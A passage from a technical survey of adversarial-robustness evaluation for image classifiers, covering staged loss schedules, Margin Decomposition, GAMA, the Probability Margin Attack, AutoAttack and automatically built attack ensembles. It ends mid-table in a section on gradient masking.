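Antoniou and colleagues then attacked 25 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, of which 15 were for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. Every attack started from the original image and took 100 steps of size ε/4, without noise or restarts, so any difference in the results came from the loss.

On all 25 models, using the cross-entropy loss and then the margin loss made a stronger attack than using either alone. It lowered robust accuracy more than the better single loss on each model, by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.08 on ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, the paper's text gives an average of 0.81 points, but the individual results average 0.84.

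Running DLR after the margin loss gained almost nothing. Compared with the better single loss, accuracy changed by between -0.06 and +0.04 points. Both losses mainly compare the correct class with the same rival, so a run that has stalled on one will probably stall on the other. In the two-dimensional example, a DLR stage would leave the attack stuck because it would keep pushing towards class 2 and lower the score of class 3 further.

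On its own, the DLR loss was weaker than the margin loss on all 25 models, by up to 1.5 points. After a cross-entropy stage, DLR matched or beat the margin loss on every model, but by at most 0.09 points. DLR's disadvantage must therefore lie early in the search, where a cross-entropy stage can replace it. Adding DLR as a third stage made little difference to the average.

### Why the order matters

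For the 15 CIFAR-10 models, Antoniou and colleagues also tested the reverse order, weighted sums, and two separate runs of 50 steps that both started from the original image. The table averages their results. Each attack used 100 steps in total.

| Attack | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 58.47% |
| Margin | 56.95% |
| Weighted sum, γ = 0.25 | 57.09% |
| Weighted sum, γ = 0.75 | 56.87% |
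| Margin, then cross-entropy | 56.20% |
| Separate runs, 50 steps each | 56.08% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin | 55.80% |

Choosing the better single loss for each model would give 56.85%. Neither sum beats that, though an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which loss was better. The paper describes γ as the weight on cross-entropy, but the results suggest that it is the weight on the margin loss. On one model, accuracy was 66.67% under cross-entropy alone, 60.40% under the margin loss alone and 60.86% under the sum with γ = 0.75, which is much closer to the margin result.

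Trying the two losses in separate runs accounts for 0.77 of the 1.05-point gain. Passing the perturbation from one loss to the next adds the other 0.28 points, an advantage that appeared on all 15 models.

Passing the perturbation from one loss to the other helped only when cross-entropy came first. When the margin loss came first, the staged attack was weaker than the two separate runs on all 15 models. The end of a margin run is therefore a worse starting point for cross-entropy than the original image.

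One likely reason is that cross-entropy raises the scores of several wrong classes at once, while the margin focuses on a single wrong class early in the attack. Another is that the margin is positive exactly when the model is wrong, so increasing it further keeps the model wrong. Cross-entropy can keep rising even as a misclassified point becomes correctly classified again. This would matter if the attack returns its last point rather than the best one it visited.

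Antoniou and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that changing the loss widens the search. They plotted the distance between successive points of the attack on three models. The distance soon became small with a single loss, but with several losses it jumped at each switch. The jumps confirm that the attack starts moving again, but not that it reaches better points, and the results of switching from margin loss to cross-entropy suggest that movement alone isn't enough.

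APGD instead tries to prevent stalling with momentum and a step size that adapts to progress. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) found that APGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step size. In Antoniou and colleagues' comparison, a three-stage attack with fixed steps beat untargeted APGD on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, whether APGD used cross-entropy or DLR.

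### Imbalanced gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a two-stage attack for a different reason. The margin's gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the rival's logit and one that lowers the correct class's logit. If the parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the larger part determines the attack's direction, even if only the smaller one leads to an error.

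An invented example with one input shows how this happens. The attack may change the input by any δ between −2 and 2. The correct logit is 2 − 2δ when δ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and stays at 3 below that range and at 1 above it. The rival's logit is 0.5 − 1.5δ throughout. The margin's slope at δ = 0 is therefore −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, so the attack increases δ.

| δ | Correct logit | Rival's logit | Margin |
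|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | −1.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | −2.5 | −3.5 |

The margin attack stops near 0.5, where the classifier is still correct. An attack that only raised the rival class's logit would go down to −2 and cause an error, but it would first make the model more confident in the correct answer. The margin attack never does this from this starting point.

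Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance for an image using only the pixels where the two parts of the margin's gradient have opposite signs. They add up the sizes of the margin's gradient over the pixels where the rival's part is larger, and separately over those where the correct class's part is larger, then divide the bigger total by the smaller. A ratio of 1 means that neither part dominates.

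They then ran 20-step PGD on five CIFAR-10 defences, using the full margin and each part alone. On a model from ordinary adversarial training, which had a low ratio, one part alone worked less well than the full margin, as expected. On the other four, which had higher ratios, raising the rival's logit alone caused more errors than the full margin did. Cross-entropy gave almost the same results as lowering the correct logit alone, so it had the same weakness.

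One cause is label smoothing, a training method that replaces the target of 100% for the right class with a lower figure and divides the rest equally among the wrong classes. The model learns to give all wrong classes similar logits, which flattens their gradients. When Ma and colleagues added label smoothing to ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%. This gain came entirely from PGD failing to find adversarial examples, since accuracy under their own attack barely changed, going from 44.70% to 44.54%.

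### The Margin Decomposition attack

The Margin Decomposition attack starts at a random point in the box and has two stages. The first stage uses only one part of the margin. Even-numbered runs raise the rival's logit, and odd-numbered runs lower the correct class's logit. The second stage uses the full margin. In the main experiments, the stages took 20 and 80 steps. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and falls towards zero along a cosine curve.

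Ma and colleagues tested 17 CIFAR-10 defences, including the following six. Four of the six have high imbalance: Adv-Interp, FeaScatter and Bilateral, which use label smoothing, and Sense.

| Model | PGD | PGD with ODI | APGD with DLR | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 73.05% | 50.85% | 52.87% | 45.07% |
| FeaScatter | 69.35% | 44.89% | 51.82% | 42.16% |
| Sense | 60.61% | 46.32% | 50.54% | 39.91% |
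| Bilateral | 61.20% | 44.73% | 46.36% | 39.39% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 54.83% | 53.66% | 52.74% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 45.32% | 47.23% | 51.22% | 44.70% |

Adv-Interp looks far more robust than TRADES under PGD, but is 7.7 points less robust under Margin Decomposition. ODI, which begins with random weights on the logits, also removes most of PGD's error on the four imbalanced models. On all 17 defences, Margin Decomposition reduced accuracy by 0.54 to 6.41 points more than the best of the other untargeted attacks.

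In the one-input example, random restarts would solve the problem, because any start below −0.5 leads to the error and three in eight starts fall there. Ma and colleagues tested whether restarts also solve it for images. They ran PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each, or 40,000 gradients per image, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The measured accuracy was still 70.70% for Adv-Interp, 64.10% for FeaScatter and 56.00% for Sense. These accuracies are 16 to 26 points higher than under Margin Decomposition.

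The two attacks were run on different numbers of images, but sampling error would explain only one or two percentage points of the difference. By the restart formula, 100 runs have a 95% chance of breaking an image if each run has a 3% chance. For most of the images that only Margin Decomposition broke, PGD's chance per run must have been below 3%.

Accuracy for Bilateral was 64.08% with the 100 restarts but 60.95% under a single 40-step run, which is odd because extra restarts should not raise accuracy. The table may have swapped the 64.08% with the neighbouring 51.52%, which is for an attack with momentum. Either figure would overstate robustness by at least 12 points.

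Most of Margin Decomposition's gain over PGD comes from attacking one logit at a time, and the sequence of stages matters much less. On Adv-Interp, PGD lowered accuracy by 17.2 points and Margin Decomposition lowered it by 45.2. Margin Decomposition still lowered it by 44.5 points without its second stage and by 43.2 with the stages in reverse order.

The problem also affects attacks that don't compute gradients. Ma and colleagues applied their two-stage losses to SPSA, which estimates slopes from pairs of nearby outputs. SPSA's success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3% on Adv-Interp and from 28.2% to 45.6% on FeaScatter.

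Antoniou and colleagues questioned whether Margin Decomposition works because it balances the gradients. Their three-stage attack alternates between cross-entropy, the margin and DLR, which all combine several logits, so imbalance should weaken it. With the same step sizes, however, it was stronger than Margin Decomposition on 13 of 15 models, so perhaps any change of loss would help.

That explanation is reasonable for those 15 models, but they don't include the four with severe imbalance. On those four, raising the rival's logit beat the full margin in a run that used one loss throughout, so switching losses can't explain the result. Running the three-stage attack on Adv-Interp would test the explanation more directly.

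### GAMA's decaying extra term

The Guided Adversarial Margin Attack, or GAMA, combines losses in a sum whose weights change during the run. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, maximise

p_m − p_y + λ · [(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (p_K − q_K)²],

where p₁ to p_K are the class probabilities at the current point and q₁ to q_K those for the clean image. The weight λ falls in equal steps to zero, after which only the first part is left. That part is the probability margin, so GAMA was using it four years before Xie and colleagues presented it as a new loss. Sriramanan and colleagues had also found that it produced stronger attacks than the margin between logits.

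The extra term rewards any change in the model's output. Its gradient weights each class by how far that class's probability has already moved. Suppose the probabilities were (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) on the clean image and are now (0.62, 0.21, 0.17), and that λ = 50. The extra term puts weights of −8, +1 and +7 on the gradients of the three probabilities, while the probability margin puts −1 on the correct class and +1 on the second. The weights sum to (−9, +2, +7), so the attack mainly raises the probability of the third class, which has been gaining faster, whereas the probability margin alone would raise that of the second.

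Sriramanan and colleagues compare this to momentum, because directions that have already produced a change get more weight. They also describe it as graduated optimisation, in which a search starts on a smoother version of a function and gradually moves to the original. For a network trained with FGSM, their plots show a smoother loss surface when the extra term is included.

GAMA starts at a random corner of the box, with every pixel changed by +ε or −ε. On ten CIFAR-10 defences, a single 100-step run left accuracy 0.3 to 1.0 points lower than the best of PGD, APGD and FAB did. It was also stronger than five runs of FAB or of APGD with DLR on all ten. Running GAMA five times lowered accuracy by only another 0.12 to 0.35 points.

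Antoniou and colleagues interpret GAMA as an attack in stages. They report that the extra term starts with 50 times the margin's weight and disappears after a quarter of the steps, so the loss changes at every step until then. With GAMA's step sizes, their three-stage attack was stronger than GAMA on 11 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and equal on two. Its average lead was 0.13 points, more than half of it from one model. Two attacks of similar strength may work for different reasons, and Antoniou and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effects of smoothing and switching would need more experiments.

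### The Probability Margin Attack

Xie and colleagues kept the procedure of Margin Decomposition and replaced the logits with probabilities. Their Probability Margin Attack, or PMA, works as follows in a run of 100 steps:

1. Draw a starting point uniformly from the box.
2. For the first 25 steps, maximise one part of the probability margin. Even-numbered runs maximise p_m, and odd-numbered runs maximise −p_y.
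3. For the other 75 steps, maximise p_m − p_y.
4. In both stages, begin with a step size of 2ε and reduce it towards zero along a cosine curve.
5. Return the point with the highest loss found in any run.

In the first stage, the step size at step k is ε · [1 + cos(π(k − 1)/25)]. At a budget of 8/255, it falls from 16 brightness levels to about 8 halfway through and to less than a tenth of a level at the end.

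The main experiments used only one run per image, so the two parts never alternated. If the software numbers its runs from 1, as the published algorithm does, the first stage always maximised −p_y. The gradient of −p_y is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y, so PGD takes the same steps for both. In that case, PMA with one run is equivalent to 25 steps on cross-entropy followed by 75 on the probability margin, which is very close to the best order found by Antoniou and colleagues.

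On the 29 RobustBench models in Xie and colleagues' main comparison, PMA reduced accuracy more than any other single attack tested, but its lead over the next best was always below 0.2 percentage points. The accuracy it left was within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on every model. On one ImageNet model, PMA took 718 seconds, compared with 22,328 for AutoAttack.

The attack needed little computation, so Xie and colleagues could test it on a million captioned web images. These had no ImageNet labels, so they counted how often the attack left the model's own prediction unchanged. For five ImageNet models, this happened on more than 59% of the usual test set and less than 19% of the web images. Many of the web images probably show things outside ImageNet's thousand classes, so the models may have been unsure of them even before the attack.

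### What the loss, the schedule and the start contribute

Xie and colleagues ran both margin losses under plain PGD and under the two-stage schedule, so readers can compare the contributions of loss and schedule. The table shows their average results for each dataset.

| Dataset | Margin, PGD | Margin, two stages | Probability margin, PGD | Probability margin, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 models | 68.58% | 67.60% | 68.26% | 67.48% |
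| CIFAR-100, 8 models | 38.21% | 37.05% | 37.74% | 36.98% |
| ImageNet, 11 models | 55.63% | 53.93% | 54.28% | 53.66% |

Under plain PGD, changing the loss from the margin to the probability margin lowers accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on ImageNet. Under the two-stage schedule, the same change lowers it by only about 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 points. Switching from plain PGD to the schedule lowers accuracy by 1.0 to 1.7 points with the margin and by 0.6 to 0.8 with the probability margin.

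Far from the decision boundary, the probability margin raises the scores of many classes at once. A first stage on a different loss can also keep the attack from focusing on one rival class too soon, so an attack that already uses one of these methods gains less from the other.

"Schedule" here includes both the change of loss and the shrinking steps. When Antoniou and colleagues gave their three-stage attack the step sizes of Margin Decomposition, average accuracy on the 15 CIFAR-10 models fell by 0.15 points, which gives an idea of how much the steps alone contribute. In Xie and colleagues' tests, PMA beat an alternating-loss attack in the style of Antoniou and colleagues by 0.16 to 0.19 points on each dataset. The shrinking steps could explain most of that lead, although the models were different. The exact length of the first stage hardly matters. On six models, any length from 15 to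 30 steps gave results within 0.07 points of each other.

The random start can have only a limited effect in PMA. A first step of 2ε moves a pixel from anywhere in its allowed range to the edge, so the noise influences the attack only through the gradient at the starting point. The first step of the second stage also moves nearly every pixel to an edge, so the first stage affects the result only by determining where the attack computes the gradient for that step.

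No experiment compares PMA with and without its noise, but the results for restarts also suggest that the start matters little. Antoniou and colleagues ran their three-stage attack, with Margin Decomposition's step sizes, from five random corners of the box. This left accuracy 0.09 points lower on average than one run from the original image, but took five times the computation. Xie and colleagues divided 100 steps among several runs of PMA. On the models they tested, two runs of 50 steps left up to 0.08 points more accuracy than one run of 100, and five runs of 20 left 0.23 to 0.46 points more, so extra starts helped less than a longer run.

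## Running several attacks and comparing their strength

Extra starts probably help PMA so little because every run searches the box in much the same way. An attack ensemble varies the search by running different attacks on each input, which takes more computation.

### The worst-case rule

An input counts as broken by an ensemble if at least one of the attacks in the ensemble breaks it. Restarts follow the same rule, but with different starting points instead of different attacks.

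In the following invented example, a model classifies ten inputs correctly before any attack. A cross marks each input that an attack breaks.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | 40% |
| B | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | | 50% |
| C | × | | | | | | × | × | | | 70% |
| A, B and C | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | 20% |

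Attack C is by far the weakest, but adding it to A lowers robust accuracy from 40% to 20%. Adding B to A instead leaves it at 40%, even though B is stronger than C. An evaluator who reported only the lowest of the three accuracies, 40%, would miss the failures on inputs 7 and 8.

The separate accuracies only set limits on the combined one. If a model has accuracy c without an attack, a under one attack and b under another, its combined accuracy is between a + b − c (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. For A and C, the combined accuracy could be anything from 10% to 40%.

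Xie and colleagues measured this effect by pairing PMA with each of 16 other attacks on ten CIFAR-10 models. On a mixture of classifiers, PMA alone left 68.43% accuracy. PGD with the DLR loss was weaker, leaving 69.55%, but adding it to PMA lowered accuracy to 68.04%. Margin Decomposition was stronger, leaving 68.59%, but adding it to PMA lowered accuracy only to 68.26%. PMA follows the same procedure as Margin Decomposition, so the two probably break many of the same images.

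### Inside AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators could test any defence without tuning the attack to it. It has four parts:

1. APGD on cross-entropy, untargeted, with one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD on a targeted version of DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
3. The targeted version of FAB, the minimum-norm attack, also with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
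4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses only the model's output scores, with one run of 5,000 queries.

An image that survives every attack takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. The software can skip an image once one attack has succeeded on it, because a second success doesn't change the result.

With APGD, the user chooses only the number of steps. The step size starts at 2ε. After the first step, each move adds three quarters of a new projected gradient step to a quarter of the previous move. At certain checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

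In a run of 100 steps, APGD's checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Between steps 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps must raise the loss for APGD to keep its step size. The long first period lets the attack explore the box with large steps, and the closer checkpoints later let it settle on a peak.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD, three with momentum and three without. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best.

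Random starts play a small part in AutoAttack. Antoniou and colleagues noted that its official code has no setting to turn off random initialisation, but the standard version doesn't repeat any run from a second random point. As in PMA, the large first step limits the influence of the starting noise. The variety among its attacks comes mainly from the different losses, target classes and search methods.

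### One target class per run

AutoAttack's use of nine target classes follows an idea from the MultiTargeted attack, which Gowal and co-workers proposed in 2019. As Antoniou and colleagues describe it, this attack divides its steps equally among several runs, each with a different wrong class t. Each run maximises z_t − z_y, the logit of t minus that of the correct class y.

The margin loss is the largest z_t − z_y over all wrong classes, and an attack may look for its maximum in either order:

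max over δ of [max over t of (z_t − z_y)] = max over t of [max over δ of (z_t − z_y)].

The left side describes an untargeted attack on the margin loss, and the right side describes a separate search for each class. Their true maxima are equal, but gradient methods don't always find them. In the earlier three-class example, the untargeted margin attack moved toward class A although only class B was reachable, so a run targeting B would have succeeded where it failed.

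CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes per image, so AutoAttack can target them all. ImageNet has 999, and AutoAttack targets the nine with the highest scores on the original image. Targeted runs also make FAB practical on ImageNet, because the untargeted version computes the gradient of every class's logit at each step.

DLR needs a small change to work with targets. With logits in descending order, Croce and Hein's targeted version is

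−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2).

If the target had the third-largest logit, the original denominator, z_(1) − z_(3), would equal the numerator while the model was still right. The loss would stay at −1, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. For the logits (4, 3, 1, 0), with the first class correct and the third as the target, the new denominator gives a loss of −3/3.5 ≈ −0.86, which changes as the logits change.

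Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted runs from random starts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs were stronger in 35 of 36 cases for APGD with DLR and in 29 of 32 for FAB. The gain for APGD ranged from about half a point to more than 12 points. On FeaScatter, one of the defences with imbalanced gradients, accuracy fell from 48.96% to 37.29%.

The comparison isn't equal, because the targeted attacks had 900 steps and the untargeted ones 500. But the extra steps are unlikely to explain the largest gains, since Ma and colleagues had found that PGD remained far behind on FeaScatter even with 100 restarts of 400 steps. On MNIST, targeting made both attacks weaker on most models, and Croce and Hein relied on Square Attack to make up for it.

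### What AutoAttack found in published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, most of them from papers at recent conferences. For 48 of the models, they measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, but that can't explain gaps this large.

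On the remaining model, accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack, and the defence's developers had reported 52.81%, a difference of three images. They had used a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradients per image.

The table shows the four parts on five models, including a defence that Xiao and co-workers published in 2020. All figures are robust accuracies.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, nine targets | FAB, nine targets | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
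|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10, FeaScatter | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| CIFAR-10, Xiao and co-workers | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

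On Carmon and colleagues' network, the targeted APGD runs broke all but one of the images that the four attacks broke together, so an evaluator could run only targeted APGD there and save a lot of time. On Xiao and co-workers' defence, running only targeted APGD would have given a robust accuracy of 32.34% instead of 18.50%. Square Attack was the strongest attack on that model and FAB broke no images, but the gradient attacks broke 194 images that Square Attack missed.

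Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four attacks overall. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, while the largest gaps were 89 points for APGD on cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. On all nine MNIST models, Square Attack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported.

Croce and Hein changed the procedure for random classifiers. APGD averaged 20 gradients at each step and ran untargeted, and Square Attack accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 predictions. They left out FAB because it stops very close to the decision boundary, where a small change in the classifier can undo the error. They also adapted the worst-case rule by choosing, for each image, the attack that did best on average over five runs, so that a single chance error would not count as a success. In seven of nine tests on random classifiers,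 AutoAttack still lowered the reported accuracy by more than 10 points.

### Building an ensemble automatically

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's parts by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, let an algorithm called AutoAE make the choice. It starts with an empty ensemble and a pool of candidate attacks, each with several possible numbers of steps. In every round, it adds the candidate with the highest value of

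(newly broken images) / (number of steps).

Suppose that attack A breaks 40 of 100 images when run for 50 steps, and the same 40 plus six more when run for 100. Attack B breaks 44 in 100 steps, including 14 that the 50-step version of A misses. AutoAE first picks the 50-step version of A, which breaks 0.80 images per step, compared with 0.46 for the 100-step version and 0.44 for B. In the second round, the 100-step version of A would add six images, or 0.06 per step, while B would add 14, or 0.14 per step. AutoAE therefore picks B, although the 100-step version of A breaks more images on its own.

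AutoAE stops when no candidate breaks any more images or when the next choice would exceed a limit on the total number of steps. If the ensemble then contains two versions of the same attack, AutoAE deletes the shorter one. This is harmless as long as the longer run breaks every image the shorter one did. That isn't certain for APGD, because its checkpoints depend on the length of the run.

Choosing greedily in this way works reasonably well because an ensemble has diminishing returns. A new attack helps only on images that no earlier attack has broken, and a larger ensemble leaves fewer of those. Liu and colleagues used this property to prove a guarantee. Let T be the total number of steps in the finished ensemble, and let Δ be the current gap between its success rate and the best rate that any ensemble from the same pool could reach in T steps. Adding that best ensemble would close the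 gap with T steps, so at least one of its members must close it at a rate of Δ/T per step or faster. AutoAE's next choice, with t steps, is at least as good and leaves a gap of at most

Δ · (1 − t/T).

After m choices that use all T steps, the gap between AutoAE's success rate and the best possible rate is at most (1 − 1/m)^m times its starting size. That factor is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, so AutoAE reaches at least 63% of the best possible success rate. This holds only for the model and images used to build the ensemble, so the ensemble has to be tested on others.

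Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for ℓ∞ attacks and one for ℓ2 attacks. They used 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two adversarially trained models, ranked only 49th and 14th in RobustBench at the time, and limited each ensemble to 1,000 steps. The ℓ∞ ensemble had four attacks and the ℓ2 ensemble had three. They then ran the ensembles without further tuning on 45 highly ranked defences, including some for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

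The result beat the best known evaluation on 29 of the 45 defences. Of these 29 gains, 22 were below 0.1 points, or fewer than ten images out of 10,000. The gains on the five ImageNet models were larger, at 0.18 to 1.44 points. One ℓ2 model's accuracy fell from 67.68% to 64.40%, while no other ℓ2 result improved by more than 0.04 points. Checking the size of the perturbations would show whether that attack stayed within its budget.

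Liu and colleagues reported that the top CIFAR-10 defence had 46.3% accuracy against an ensemble built specifically for it, 20 points below the 66.53% they measured with their general ensemble. The lower figure is probably an error, because both ensembles drew on the same pool of familiar attacks, and Xie and colleagues later ran 17 attacks on what appears to be the same model and still measured 66.52%.

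### Composite Adversarial Attacks

Mao and co-workers proposed another automatic method, Composite Adversarial Attacks (CAA), in 2021. According to Liu and colleagues, it arranges attacks in a chain, each starting from the point the previous one reached. It is therefore closer to the staged attacks of Antoniou and colleagues than to AutoAttack. Because the perturbations build up along the chain, CAA has to clip or rescale them to stay within the budget.

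CAA uses a genetic algorithm to search for chains of attacks that succeed on many images in few steps. These goals conflict, so the search returns a set of chains, from fast and weak to slow and strong, and the user has to pick one. The user also sets the length of the chain, while AutoAE determines the number of attacks automatically. Liu and colleagues estimate that AutoAE needed about half as much GPU time as CAA to build an ensemble.

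AutoAE and CAA produced attacks of nearly equal strength. Across the 13 defences with results for both, AutoAE's ensemble was stronger on nine, equal on three and weaker on one, and the two never differed by more than 0.09 points. CAA had the advantage of a separate search for each defence, while AutoAE used the same ensemble for every defence with the same norm.

### How much more attacks add

To test a very large ensemble, Xie and colleagues started with PMA and added 16 other attacks one by one on ten CIFAR-10 models. On nine of the models, accuracy under all 17 attacks was only 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. On the tenth, the mixture of classifiers, it was 0.99 points lower.

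After the first five attacks, the remaining 12 broke at most five more images on each of the nine ordinary models, but 51 more on the mixture. So a large ensemble can still be worth running on an unusual defence, even if it adds very little on most adversarially trained networks.

The order of the attacks affects how useful each one looks, so a small gain late in the sequence doesn't mean the attack is weak. When Xie and colleagues added multi-targeted APGD with DLR to PMA alone, it broke 52 more images on the mixture. When they added it as the 15th attack, it broke only eight, because earlier attacks had already broken the rest.

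For routine use, they recommend an ensemble of two attacks, PMA and multi-targeted APGD. On each of the 29 models in their main comparison, it lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, in about a quarter of the time. AutoAttack also includes multi-targeted APGD, its most dependable part, so the main difference is that PMA replaces the other three.

AutoAE's ℓ∞ ensemble has a similar number of gradient steps, and five models seem to appear in both papers. The accuracies of these models under the two ensembles differ by at most 0.04 points, even though the attacks were chosen in quite different ways.

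### Equal budgets

An attack can look stronger than another simply because it was given more computation, so fair comparisons usually give each attack the same number of gradient evaluations. Counting steps is not always enough, because the computation per step varies. A step of APGD takes one forward and one backward pass, a step of FAB takes more, and a Square Attack query takes only a forward pass. Xie and colleagues report that AutoAttack takes 4,900 steps, which doesn't match the 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries in Croce and Hein's description.

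AttackBench, a public benchmark of gradient-based attacks, limits the total number of forward and backward passes an attack can use per image. It scores each attack by how close its perturbations come to the smallest found by any tested attack.

Running time is easier to measure than the number of passes, but it depends on the hardware and on whether the software skips images once an attack has succeeded on them. Skipping saves most of the running time on a weak model but little on a robust one, so a speed advantage on one model may not hold on another.

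An attack also has to run for the number of steps it was set up for. Croce and Hein found that when APGD has more steps available, it explores for longer, so the loss rises more slowly but ends higher. Stopping a 1,000-step run after 100 steps would therefore make APGD look weaker than it would in a run set up for 100 steps.

Equal budgets can still put one method at a disadvantage. Xie and colleagues compared PMA with Adaptive AutoAttack on seven models, giving each attack 100 steps, and PMA was stronger on all of them. Adaptive AutoAttack uses its earlier runs to find good starting directions, but this takes several restarts, and 100 steps leave little room for them. In two of the seven rows of results, the two attacks compared with PMA have identical figures, which suggests a copying error.

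The comparison by Antoniou and colleagues needs similar care. Their three-stage attack beat both untargeted APGD and FAB on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, and it beat the best of AutoAttack's three gradient-based parts by an average of 0.42 points. To match their own attack's budget, they ran these parts untargeted for 100 steps and without restarts. That is a reasonable test of single attacks but not of the full AutoAttack, which gives two of the parts nine targets each and combines the successes of all three with those of Square Attack.

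The three-stage attack was weaker than the full AutoAttack ensemble on the five models, out of 15, for which Croce and Hein had already published AutoAttack results. AutoAttack reduced accuracy on those models by a further 0.33 to 1.02 points.

The choice of test images can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of ensemble. Liu and colleagues ran their ensemble on five ImageNet models, using both the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses and the full set of 50,000. Accuracy differed between the two sets by 0.15 to 0.45 points, more than most of the gains they reported over earlier evaluations.

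### Counting images in pairs

On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.01 percentage points of accuracy is one image. When two attacks run on the same images and the same model, a difference of a few hundredths of a point can be meaningful, even though the standard error for a robust accuracy near 71% is about 0.45 points. The standard error describes how much the accuracy would vary with a fresh sample of images, and most of this variation cancels in the comparison because a sample with many easy images helps both attacks.

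What matters is how many images only one of the attacks breaks. Let b be the number that only the first breaks and c the number that only the second breaks. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n for n images. If the attacks are equally strong, its standard error is about

√(b + c)/n.

Images that both attacks break, or that neither breaks, don't affect the comparison. Xie and colleagues don't list b and c, but one can calculate them from the accuracy under each attack alone and under both together. The table gives them for three comparisons with PMA.

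| Model and rival attack | Only PMA breaks | Only the rival breaks | PMA's lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, PGD with DLR | 151 | 39 | 112 images | 13.8 images |
| Mixture, Margin Decomposition | 33 | 17 | 16 images | 7.1 images |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, Margin Decomposition | 7 | 3 | 4 images | 3.2 images |

In the first row, PMA's lead is about eight standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to the choice of images. If the two attacks had been run on separate samples of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would have been about 65 images, and the same lead would be less than two standard errors. In the second row, the lead is 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence. The third row is no evidence either way, because two equally strong attacks would split ten images at least as unevenly as 7 to 3 about a third of the time.

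These calculations leave out the randomness in the attacks themselves. An evaluator can measure it by repeating each attack with several random seeds, and can then compare the attacks' averages. Reporting only the best seed would favour whichever attack had more tries, and combining the successes of all seeds would be the same as using restarts, which count towards the budget.

Even AutoAttack's results vary slightly between papers. Liu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues seem to share five models, and their AutoAttack accuracies for these differ by 0.01 to 0.04 percentage points. Xie and colleagues state that PMA surpassed AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models, but their table shows PMA ahead on two and tied on one, with AutoAttack ahead on the other 26 models. PMA's lead on each of the two was three images, or 0.03 points, which is within the range of the differences between the papers.

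## What these methods reveal about gradient masking, and what they miss

Small differences between attack ensembles matter little if gradient masking makes all their gradient-based attacks fail. The right response depends on what causes the masking, because a technique that overcomes one cause can be useless against another.

### Causes of masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence's design can cause masking. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes an operation without a useful derivative or because of numerical errors. Stochastic gradients change with randomness in the model. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, such as when a defence runs an optimisation loop on the image before classifying it. The paper examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven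 relied on one of these effects. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Sharp curvature near the image is a further cause. The paper treats it separately because a network acquires it in training.

| Cause | Random start or restarts | Averaging gradients over noise | Another loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation without a useful derivative | No help | Usually no help | No help |
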